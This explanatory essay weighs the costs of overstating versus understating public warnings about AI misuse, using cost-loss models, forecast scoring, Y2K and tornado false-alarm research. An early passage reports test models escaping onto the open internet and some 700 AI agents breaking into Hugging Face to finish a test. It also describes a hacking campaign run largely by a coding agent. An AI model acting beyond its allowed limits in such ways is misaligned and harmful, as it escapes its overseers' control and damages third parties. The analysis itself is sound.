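# The costs of overstating and understating AI misuse risks in public warnings

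## What a public warning about AI misuse is, and how it can be wrong

A public warning about AI misuse is a statement to the general public that someone is using, or may soon use, an AI system to do deliberate harm. A warning that overstates the risk can reduce trust or leave people feeling helpless, while one that understates it leaves them unprepared and later discredits its source.

A warning alone can move markets. In the first week of December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, called for a faster switch to newer encryption because AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in some current methods. Bitcoin, whose security also relies on cryptography, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity firms rose sharply as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi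 and Kay, 2026). By Saturday a US official was assuring people that "bank accounts are not being drained."

Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out onto the open internet, and about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another AI firm, Hugging Face, in an effort to complete the test, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). This was not misuse, because no person intended the break-in. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, describes a spying campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. That campaign was misuse, even though Anthropic's coding agent carried out much of it by itself, because people had set the agent to work against government targets in several countries.

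The harms considered here are hacking, fraud, biological weapons, and faked images, audio and video. Once the public knows that fakes exist, a guilty person can also claim that genuine evidence is fake, a problem called the liar's dividend.

### Kinds of warning

Warnings differ in what they claim, and so in how they can be checked. The simplest is a company's statement about what its own model can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the level the company calls "critical" for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's warning about the hacking skill of its Claude Mythos model was also of this kind. Someone with access to the model can settle such a claim with a test, but the test can't show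 whether anyone will use the ability to cause harm, or get away with it.

Other warnings report misuse that has already happened. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. This is stronger evidence than a capability claim because the people and the attempts were real. But a company sees only its own users, and it may detect more misuse as its methods improve, which Guru and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the rise. They also note that their scores measure how worrying a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

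A forecast makes a claim about something that hasn't happened yet. In late August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter about AI and hacking. It predicted a growing number of increasingly complicated attacks in the months ahead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later events can show whether a forecast was right if it is specific enough, but this one is so vague that almost any outcome except a lull would fit it.

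An official advisory adds instructions to its description of a threat, and those can be wrong too. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warned that criminals were using AI to commit fraud on a larger scale and more believably. It advised people to agree on a secret word with their family and, if a caller claimed to be from their bank, to hang up, look up the number and call back. It also recommended looking for distorted hands and unrealistic eyes in pictures. That advice has probably become outdated faster than the secret word, because image generators improve and a secret word doesn't depend on them.

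Documents often mix these kinds. When Anthropic and OpenAI jointly confirmed the encryption weaknesses on 5 December 2026, they published a short text in which they described what researchers had found while testing unreleased models and urged everyone to move to the newer encryption.

### Who hears a warning, and what they can do with it

Members of the public can change a few habits, such as adopting the secret word the FBI recommends, which is free. Against many other threats they can do little at home; they cannot update a hospital's computers, for example. They can still move their savings, press their representatives, or decide whom to believe next time, and these choices depend on how serious they think the threat is.

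Defenders, such as a company's security staff, can use far more detail. Guru and colleagues sorted the banned accounts' behaviour by a standard catalogue of attack techniques, which helps defenders decide what to watch for but is nearly unreadable for anyone else. Defenders also need to know about timing, because they have limited hours and a long list of things to fix.

Lawmakers and regulators can spend money, set deadlines and restrict access to models. In June 2026 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, cut the time government officials have to deal with serious software flaws to three days, citing AI threats as the reason (Satter, *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns*, 2026). A rule like this creates work for people even if the warning behind it was wrong.

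Would-be attackers also follow the news, and they can learn from a warning that a method works or that a target is weak. The risk of drawing them to a method they had not considered is called an attention hazard. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI named no affected encryption method and wrote that they were not publishing their techniques or the exact dates of discovery. Leaving out such details also makes a threat harder for everyone else to judge, and Caputo and colleagues found that even cybersecurity experts had struggled that week to tell how severe the threat was. A warning with enough detail for defenders may be useful to attackers, while a vaguer, safer one leaves the public to imagine the rest, so no wording serves all four audiences equally well.

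### Four ways to be too strong or too weak

A warning can overstate or understate how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it will come, and how much AI adds to what attackers could already do. Calling a warning "overblown" doesn't specify which of these it exaggerates. Overstating means presenting any of them as greater or nearer than the evidence available at the time supports, and understating means the reverse.

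Suppose the evidence supports every part of this warning about AI scams, whose wording and figures are invented: "Within the next year, about one household in a hundred will get a call from a criminal using an AI copy of a relative's voice; a family that falls for it will typically lose about $2,000, and the copied voice makes this old trick about twice as likely to work." Each row below changes only one part of the warning.

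| Scale | Overstated | Understated |
|---|---|---|
| How likely | "Within the next year, your family will get one of these calls." | "Within the next year, hardly anyone will get one of these calls." |
| How bad | "A family that falls for it will lose everything it has." | "A family that falls for it will lose the price of a dinner." |
| How soon | "By the end of this week, one household in a hundred will have had such a call." | "It will be ten years before one household in a hundred has had such a call." |
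| How much AI adds | "Before AI, no criminal could pass himself off as a relative on the phone." | "This is the same old phone trick, and the copied voice makes no difference." |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. It measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they have, such as a web search. A warning can be right about the number of calls, the losses and the timing but still mislead people about uplift, and so point them to the wrong remedy. If the copied voice makes the trick twice as likely to work, limits on voice-copying software are worth discussing. If it makes no difference, those limits wouldn't help the victims, and the effort should go into whatever stops ordinary phone fraud.

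A warning can also overstate one part of a risk while understating another. "Your family will get this call, but it's only the old trick again" exaggerates how likely the call is and plays down what AI adds. Much overstatement contains nothing false. "Criminals can now copy your mother's voice" may be true, but it leaves out how many criminals do it and how often it works, and a worried listener may guess too high.

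### Calibration, false alarms and misses

A warning is judged against the evidence available at the time, so a single outcome cannot show whether it was fair. Someone who says a harm has a one in ten chance of happening has not made a mistake just because it happens or doesn't happen.

Probability forecasts can be judged only as a series. A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events it calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Suppose an agency names twenty new kinds of AI fraud over several years, gives each a 10% chance of becoming widespread, and two of them do. The agency is calibrated. If it had called all twenty "almost certain", it would have badly overstated the risk, even though the outcomes were the same.

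A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the harm, and a miss is a harm that no warning preceded. If each of the agency's twenty statements counts as a warning, eighteen were false alarms, even though the agency judged the odds correctly every time. So a long list of false alarms does not prove that a source exaggerates, because the source may be warning about unlikely harms. If a twenty-first fraud then spreads that the agency never mentioned, that is a miss, and a tally of the warnings issued will not include it.

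These measures don't fit AI misuse warnings well. Calibration can only be measured over many numerical forecasts, but warnings in this field tend to come one at a time and use words like "could" and "serious". Some warnings also look like false alarms only because people heeded them and prevented the harm (the preparedness paradox). Finally, false alarm and miss are yes-or-no categories, while the four scales are matters of degree. If an agency warns of $2,000 losses and families lose $20,000, it has neither raised a false alarm nor missed the fraud, but it has understated the losses by a factor of ten.

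### The message issued and the message heard

People act on the message they hear, which often differs from the one the source issued. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page call to action for leaders of organisations. They wrote that they expected the newest AI models to transform "both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Much of the rest was security advice that the agencies themselves described as "not new", such as installing updates faster and retiring unsupported systems.

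Press coverage changed the message on all four scales. The Guardian's headline, *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away* (Basford Canales), overstated the harm, since the agencies had not used the word "devastating" or mentioned attacks on governments. The Decoder's summary, *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, credited the Guardian with the claim that models capable of "taking down governments" were months away. Gadget Review exaggerated further in *Why Intel Agencies Say AI Could Destroy Governments By Next Year* (Landes). TechRadar's headline for *Act now* (Fadilpašić, 2026) overstated AI's role by describing general-purpose systems as models "specialized for cyber attacks". Computer Weekly's headline, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, understated how soon and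 how likely the attacks were, since the agencies had written that adversaries were already using AI. Satter's report for Reuters was more sober, describing the statement as light on details and mostly repeating standard advice.

Headlines are short, so editors first cut the qualifications: that AI will help defenders too, that the text was for executives, that most of the advice was old. The agencies share the blame, though, because they wrote "The timeline is not years, it is months" without naming an event or giving a probability. A reporter who wanted to tell readers what would happen in those months had to guess.

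Messages also reach people they weren't written for. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their change of encryption. It told them to find and remove several methods not approved for those networks, including some that cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin explained in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA did not claim anyone had broken these methods. An engineer on a military network would read this as an order to clear out old equipment, but a bitcoin owner could easily read it as news that bitcoin was no longer safe. On the same day the NSA and two other US offices published a separate joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quoted that reassurance in the body of the article, where people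 who read only headlines would not see it.

The gap between a warning and its news coverage complicates any later count of false alarms, because the person counting has to choose which message to count. If no government has fallen to an AI system by the summer of 2027, a reader who remembers the Gadget Review headline will conclude that the intelligence agencies raised a false alarm, even though they never predicted that a government would fall.

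## How likely must a harm be before a warning is worth giving?

If the summer of 2027 passes without a major AI attack, that alone won't show that the Five Eyes agencies were wrong to warn. Both warning and staying silent have downsides. Warning people about an unlikely harm makes sense when the harm would be very large and the precaution against it takes little money or effort.

### The cost-loss rule

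Meteorologists have a standard way of working out when a warning pays. Let p be the probability that the harm comes, C the cost of acting on the warning, and L the loss that acting prevents. People who act pay C whatever happens. People who don't act lose nothing if the harm stays away and L if it comes, so on average they lose p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, which is the same as

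p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the warning threshold. If acting costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. When the probability of harm is exactly 2%, fifty warnings cost 50 units in precautions and prevent, on average, one loss of 50, so people break even. At 5%, twenty warnings cost 20 units and still prevent an average of one loss of 50, even though the harm would not have occurred in the other nineteen cases.

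If a calibrated source follows this rule and warns of harms it thinks are 2% to 10% likely, at least 90% of those harms won't happen. Near the bottom of that range, about 98% won't. Most good warnings about rare disasters are therefore false alarms, and a source whose warnings always come true is probably not warning people about some risks they would want to know about.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assign costs to the events in Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour lose $60 in total, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. A boy who judged the odds perfectly should therefore have shouted whenever he thought a wolf was at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his shouts could then have been false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three.

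L is only the part of the damage that acting prevents. If the advice in a warning halves the loss instead of preventing it, L falls from 50 to 25 and the threshold doubles to 4%. If people can do nothing at all, L is zero, and by this calculation no probability is high enough to justify warning them. A danger can therefore be worth announcing to defenders who can act on it but not to the general public.

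The rule also requires a value for p, which for AI misuse is usually a rough guess. If informed people's estimates of a harm's probability range from 0.5% to 10%, a threshold of 2% doesn't settle whether to warn.

### What a false alarm costs the next warning

The analysis so far treats each warning separately. But a false alarm may make people slower to respond next time, though researchers disagree about how much. A source that stayed silent or offered reassurance before a disaster may also lose trust. To include these effects, let r be the share of people who respond to a warning, k the future cost of a false alarm, and m the future cost of a miss.

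If the source warns, the people who respond pay C, the others run the risk, and the source pays k if nothing happens. The expected cost is rC + (1 − r)pL + (1 − p)k. If the source stays silent, the expected cost is p(L + m). Warning is cheaper when

p > (rC + k) / (rL + k + m)

If C stays at 1, L stays at 50, and 80% of people respond (r = 0.8), the threshold depends on k and m as follows.

| Future cost of a false alarm (k) | Future cost of a miss (m) | Warn when the harm is likelier than |
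|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 42 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 98 | 2% |
| 0 | 42 | 1% |

This extension and its numbers are an illustration. Nobody could look up k or m for a real AI warning, and treating all lost trust as two fixed sums is crude. Still, a k of 2 more than triples the threshold, even though it is small beside a loss of 50, because false alarms are much more common than hits at low probabilities. A miss has to damage credibility 49 times as much as a false alarm to bring the threshold back down to 2%.

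If false alarms and misses don't damage the source's credibility, the share of people who respond, r, cancels out, since a warning that half the public ignores does half the good and imposes half the burden. If false alarms do damage credibility, a low response makes a warning harder to justify, because the source risks the same credibility to protect fewer people. With k at 2, m at 0 and only 40% of people responding, the threshold rises to about 11%.

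### What each side of the AI argument takes to be large

People who argue about AI warnings rarely put numbers on these quantities, but it's often possible to tell which one they have in mind.

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar who studies talk of cyber catastrophe, argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) that warnings of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism, and that warnings about AI repeat the mistake. His claim is hard to check, since nobody knows where officials would otherwise have looked, but heeding a warning can take attention away from other threats even when issuing it takes little effort.

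The political scientist John Mueller thinks AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compares the claim that AI has a 10% chance of doing so within a decade to a century of failed prophecies. These include a British prime minister's statement that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. People make the same case against warnings of misuse. But Morgenthau and the others spoke as if disaster were certain, and their mistakes are much weaker evidence against a claim of 10% than against another claim of certainty.

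AI companies that give warnings seem to be thinking mostly of L. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses an Axios report from October 2026 that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major catastrophe, which they expected within six to twelve months. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and they were hurrying to brief members of Congress. Presumably m matters to them too, because a company that foresaw such an attack and kept quiet would have to explain its silence. Lawson responds that catastrophe is a standard theme in American cybersecurity debates, and that reporters treat the worry of important people as if it were evidence of a threat.

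Others share the worry but advise waiting for a better moment to warn the public, because they believe k is large. Since k and m describe the audience's future behaviour, evidence about how people react could in principle settle this part of the disagreement, even if people still disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

### Audiences that tire of false alarms

Roulston and Smith built a version of the cost-loss rule that replaces the fixed penalty for each false alarm with a compliance rate that depends on the warning threshold. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, so fewer people act on the warnings.

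In Roulston and Smith's simplest case, all forecast probabilities from 0% to 100% are equally common, and the share of people who act on a warning equals the threshold, the probability at which forecasters warn. So 10% of people act if forecasters warn at 10%, and everyone acts if they warn only when certain. When precautions cost almost nothing, warning at a threshold t prevents a share t(1 − t²) of all losses. That is about 10% of losses at a threshold of 10%, 17% at 90%, and 38% at the best threshold, which is 1/√3, or about 58%. The ordinary cost-loss rule would have put the threshold near zero. Roulston and Smith noticed that 58% is close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather, a figure that otherwise looks far too high.

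Roulston and Smith's more realistic case counts against holding back AI warnings until the danger is fairly certain. When confident forecasts are rare, as they are for extreme weather, and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are very rare. The large savings, over 50% in the best case, arise only where confident forecasts are fairly common and people are mildly intolerant of false alarms. In that case the best threshold was about 30%, against a C/L of 1%. Warnings about catastrophic misuse are more like those about extreme weather, so waiting for confidence would probably win back little trust and leave most of the danger unannounced. This result comes from a model, though, and Roulston and Smith wrote that the real relation between thresholds and compliance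 was poorly understood.

A forecaster who only says "act now" is guessing what it would cost each listener to act, how much each would lose if the harm occurred, and how many false alarms each would tolerate. Announcing a probability instead lets listeners compare it with their own costs.

In a laboratory study, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) paid students to play 100 rounds of a game. In each round, players could either pay a fixed 25 or 75 tokens, depending on their group, or risk losing 100. Some players saw the probability of the loss, some got a plain recommendation, some got both and some got neither. Recommendations were better at keeping players on the choice that was best by default, but probabilities were better at getting them to abandon it when the odds called for that, which is what a warning has to do. Bolton and Katok think the reason may be that a recommendation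 sounds certain, so players lose faith in it when it turns out wrong. Giving both captured most of the benefit of each. However, losses came up half the time on average, so the results may not apply to a 2% risk of disaster.

### The norm of one permitted alarm

Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, has argued that the ordinary use of "crying wolf" does damage. The boy in the fable lied, but people now apply the phrase to anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. Grace points out that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip up the hill, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She suspects that people who see real dangers in AI keep quiet until the danger is undeniable, because they expect to be allowed only one alarm and fear that an unfulfilled warning will discredit everyone on their side.

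This norm amounts to a very large k. If k is 50, as bad as the disaster itself, and m is 0, the threshold rises from 2% to 56%, so a source that accepted the norm would not warn of a disaster it thought 50% likely.

Listeners may overreact to false alarms, and anyone giving a warning may have to plan for that, but this reply concedes Grace's point that the norm is a bad one. A stronger objection applies even if the listeners are rational, because a false alarm is worse for the neighbours than for the shepherd, relative to what each could lose. Suppose that for the shepherd a false alarm is a hundredth as bad as losing the flock, while for the neighbours, who must drop their work and run, it is a tenth as bad as anything they would lose. At a 5% chance of a wolf, he is right to shout and they are right to stay where they are. After twenty such shouts they will have learned to ignore him, even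 when the wolf is there. An AI company that publishes a warning is in the shepherd's position, and the hospital technicians who must spend the weekend installing updates are in the neighbours' position.

The objection is strongest when every alarm sounds the same. If the shepherd shouts "5%" on some days and "50%" on others, his neighbours can ignore the first and respond to the second. In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy gives the number every time, but after two quiet days the villagers conclude that he is an alarmist, and on the third day the wolf eats them. Woods blames the villagers. A commenter replied that it depends on what the boy is doing, because if he announces a wolf whenever he thinks the chance is over 5%, people will reasonably treat him like an oversensitive car alarm.

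Grace also argues that someone who only ever claims a small chance of harm can keep raising alarms forever without being proved wrong. She proposes recording many predictions and scoring them.

### Why one quiet outcome proves little, and many can prove a lot

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares a theory that gives a 2% chance of disaster on each occasion with one that gives no chance at all. He calculates that if a person starts out thinking the two equally likely, three occasions without a disaster should move the odds only from 50–50 to 48.5–51.5. If the first theory had given a 90% chance each time, the same three occasions should have cut belief in it to about one in a thousand. The higher the odds of disaster a source gives, the faster trust in it should fall when nothing happens.

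Alexander also describes a kind of warning that people wrongly count as a series of failures. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor's claim was only that some dose would kill, and nobody knew which. Alexander thinks warnings about successive AI models are like this, because each model is more capable than the last. He accepts that this doesn't excuse someone who predicts before every election that the winners will abolish democracy, since nothing makes that more likely with each election. The comparison with the drug seems fair for AI misuse where the danger depends on what the model can do. It seems weaker where the danger depends on how many criminals want to do harm, because that number need not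 rise with every release.

A long series of forecasts, however, can be graded, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The imaginary agency that gave twenty AI frauds a 10% chance each, and saw two of them spread, scores 0.09. An agency that gave all twenty a 95% chance scores 0.81. An agency that gave 50% to four of the frauds, including the two that spread, and 0% to the rest scores 0.05, because it better separated the dangerous frauds from the others.

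The score is least useful for rare disasters. An agency that had given all twenty frauds a 0% chance would score 0.10, barely worse than the calibrated one. Some scorers prefer a logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned 0% to something that then happens. Even with that rule, it takes a long time to find out whose estimates for rare events were right. If a source warns of a hundred independent harms, giving each a 2% chance, and the 2% is exactly correct, there is still a 13% chance that none of them will happen.

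Few AI misuse warnings state a probability, but the companies' expectation of a catastrophe within six to twelve months at least has a deadline, so by October 2027 it will be clear whether the catastrophe happened. If it hasn't, that will count heavily against anyone who thought it 90% likely, but hardly at all against anyone who thought it 10% likely.

### The year-2000 bug

Scoring warnings is also difficult because a warning can look like a false alarm when people prevented the harm. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year-2000 (Y2K) computer bug.

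Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s experts were warning of failures in payrolls, banks, power stations and lifts. Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem. When 2000 arrived, Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice and a spy satellite system developed a fault, but there was no serious disruption anywhere.

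The people who ran the Y2K repairs credited them with averting harm, but they were judging their own work. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate's special committee on the problem judged the spending necessary. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) concluded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known" because people had dealt with the worst of it.

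In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) thought most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, as he had also said before 2000. His best evidence is that Italy, which started late and repaired only critical systems, and the many small firms that did next to nothing did not suffer noticeably more than the countries and companies that had spent heavily. He argued that it would have been enough to protect the few systems that could not be allowed to stop and fix the others as they broke. In cost-loss terms, the right L was the extra damage that early repair prevented compared with quick repair afterwards, which was small for most systems.

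The Cooperation Center argued that Italy and other late starters got the same repairs for less. In 1996 experts put the cost at $1 or $2 per line of code, but better tools cut it to a few cents, and latecomers could learn from others which equipment needed no attention. The Senate committee added that it had probably underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Quiggin replied that if copying was so easy, Australia should have waited and copied too. That is a fair objection, but somebody had to go first, and the Center argued that the countries most dependent on computers couldn't safely wait.

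The dispute can be partly settled because some of the evidence dates from before the new year. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Repairs can't explain that gap, so the warnings about lifts and power stations overstated the risk, at least by late 1999. The warnings about financial software may well have been sound. For AI misuse, too, the best chance of getting round the paradox is to test the danger before anyone acts on the warning, or to compare people who took the precaution with people who didn't.

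Quiggin also noticed that the paradox can protect a person who exaggerates. An official who argued for waiting would have taken the blame for any failure, and in the United States might have faced a lawsuit, while one who argued for repairing everything ran almost no risk because he could credit a quiet outcome to the repairs. For these officials m was enormous and k was close to zero, whatever their values for the public. Quiggin complained that neither the Australian nor the American government ever published a proper comparison of what the repairs cost and what they achieved.

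## Do false alarms make people stop responding?

Tornado warnings are useful for measuring how much a false alarm reduces the effect of the next warning, which is the quantity k in the warning threshold. American forecasters issue many tornado warnings that turn out to be false alarms. They can't attribute these to successful prevention, because nobody can prevent a tornado. Officials who warned about the Y2K bug could credit computer repairs when 2000 began with few problems.

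The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less to warnings after false alarms. In 1984 the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported laboratory experiments in which he measured people's physical reactions to repeated false alarms. He concluded that people become less willing to respond. Barnes (2006), in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, reports the usual objection that laboratory experiments leave out the news media and the people around us.

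### Tornado deaths

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. About three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms. This share, the false alarm ratio, varies around the country. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used the variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance notice. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly, the typical gap between a place and the average). They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had cut deaths by 4–11%.

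This is probably the best evidence for the effect outside a laboratory, because a death count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe anyone hearing a warning; they inferred that people who had experienced more false alarms were less likely to take cover. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences.

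Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance notice affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

### What people say they did

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone in counties affected by 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, each within a month of the event. They compared what people had done with their county's false alarm ratio over about three years. Their estimates imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. The response rate was only 11%, and the sample overrepresented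 women, white people and people over 65. Trainor and colleagues asked readers to be very cautious about the result.

On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% of these people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although over half the warnings had been false in most of the areas. Once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict how people rated it, and the rating didn't predict who acted. People who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer.

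They also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable prediction that hadn't come true. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and some of them thought forecasters had lied. About 7% meant a siren test or a faulty siren. Some confusion is to be expected, because the Weather Service has no way to tell the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why.

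*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that neither the actual share of tornado warnings that were false nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted after one. It used four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States, run in the summer of 2016, and matched each person's postal code to five years of county records. On average, 87–88% of warnings were false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where all of them were. The average respondent put the share below 40%. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

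Most respondents didn't seem to resent false alarms either. They reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and about the same amount of anger. Lim and colleagues found that 58% of respondents agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen and follow directions next time, while 38% agreed that it would make them second-guess the next warning.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

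Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two surveys. Based on the published significance levels, Trainor and colleagues' result is compatible with a fall of roughly 7% to 28% in the odds of acting for every ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio, while the surveys by Lim and colleagues are compatible with a fall of about 6% at most.

The definition of "acting" probably explains more. Lim and colleagues asked one yes-or-no question covering both going to a safe place and collecting supplies. In the telephone survey, the false-alarm ratio had its largest effect on sheltering and a smaller one on looking for information or protecting property. The online surveys would count someone who gathered batteries but didn't shelter as having acted, though that person could still die in the tornado. The online respondents may also have been recalling a warning from years before.

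Very few of the people who hear a tornado warning die, and surveys can't include those who do. If false alarms made a small number of people slower to take shelter, deaths could rise noticeably without a survey of thousands detecting any effect. So the death counts and the online surveys could both be right. It's also possible that people respond less when the false alarm rate rises from 50% to 75%, but that a rise from 85% to 100% makes no further difference. South-easterners would then show little effect because nearly all of them live in areas at the top of the range.

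People's beliefs about the false alarm ratio are a worse guide to how they will respond than the ratio itself. A higher perceived ratio went with more protective action in the online surveys and made no difference in the telephone survey. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a study of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, found that it went with less evacuation. As in the American surveys, the residents' beliefs bore little relation to the actual ratio. Behavior may also affect belief, since people who take shelter at every siren have more reason to remember false alarms than people who ignore sirens.

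It is unclear how the false alarm ratio could change what people do if they can't estimate it. They may learn from false alarms without counting them, or copy neighbours who have stopped responding. The ratio may also be a proxy for some other feature of the county. On balance, the tornado evidence suggests that false alarms do reduce sheltering, because the casualty figures and the telephone survey agree and rest on quite different data, but the estimated size of the effect deserves little weight.

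### One or two false alarms

Almost none of the weather evidence suggests that a single false alarm destroys trust in a source. In 1996 officials ordered parts of South Carolina to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and then for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. According to Barnes, residents told the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter that the unnecessary evacuations hadn't made them less willing to leave again, and that an official order was only one of the things they considered. But hurricanes, unlike tornadoes, give people days to look for other information.

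In Barnes's survey of 419 people who live on or beside floodplains in Denver, 77% said one or two false alarms or close calls would not reduce their confidence in later warnings, and 78% wanted more warnings even if that meant more false alarms. Barnes warns that people may not act as they say they will, and only about one in six of those who got the questionnaire returned it.

Officials tend to expect false alarms to affect the public more than themselves. Barnes mentions an earlier study in which emergency managers reported that false alarms hadn't reduced their own confidence but believed they would reduce everyone else's. That belief can do harm even if it is mistaken. Mackie (2016) points out in *'Deaf Ears'* that agencies worried about tiring people with warnings may play down a danger or delay a warning.

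### The road-salting experiment

Researchers can't randomly assign people to live with more tornado warnings, but they can do something similar in a game. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students at the University of Washington run a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, a player saw a forecast temperature and either paid $1,000 to salt the roads or risked a $5,000 penalty if it froze. Under the cost-loss rule, players should salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%.

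Most players also had a computer adviser that told them whether to salt. LeClerc set it to recommend salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, depending on the group, so some players got many more false alarms than others. The weather was the same for everyone, and it froze on 18 nights. The results cover 354 players, including a control group with no adviser.

| Adviser recommends salting from | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance | Average cost of a player's choice |
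|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means players' choices agreed with the advice no more often than those of the control group, who never saw it. The last column is the expected cost per night given the true odds, so luck with the weather doesn't affect it.

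Players who got the most false alarms trusted the adviser least, followed it less than the 20% and 30% groups did, and made the most expensive choices. LeClerc and his supervisor, Susan Joslyn, called the effect moderate and false alarms a "subtle contributing factor", according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Even this may overstate the cry-wolf effect a little, because an adviser that recommends salting at a 10% chance of freezing sometimes gives bad advice, which players were right to ignore.

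Reducing false alarms helped only up to a point. Cutting them from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to anything LeClerc measured. The 40% group gave its adviser the highest trust rating but ignored it, presumably because it had given no warning on 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze. Ranking the four advisers by trust would therefore have produced quite a different order from ranking them by what players did.

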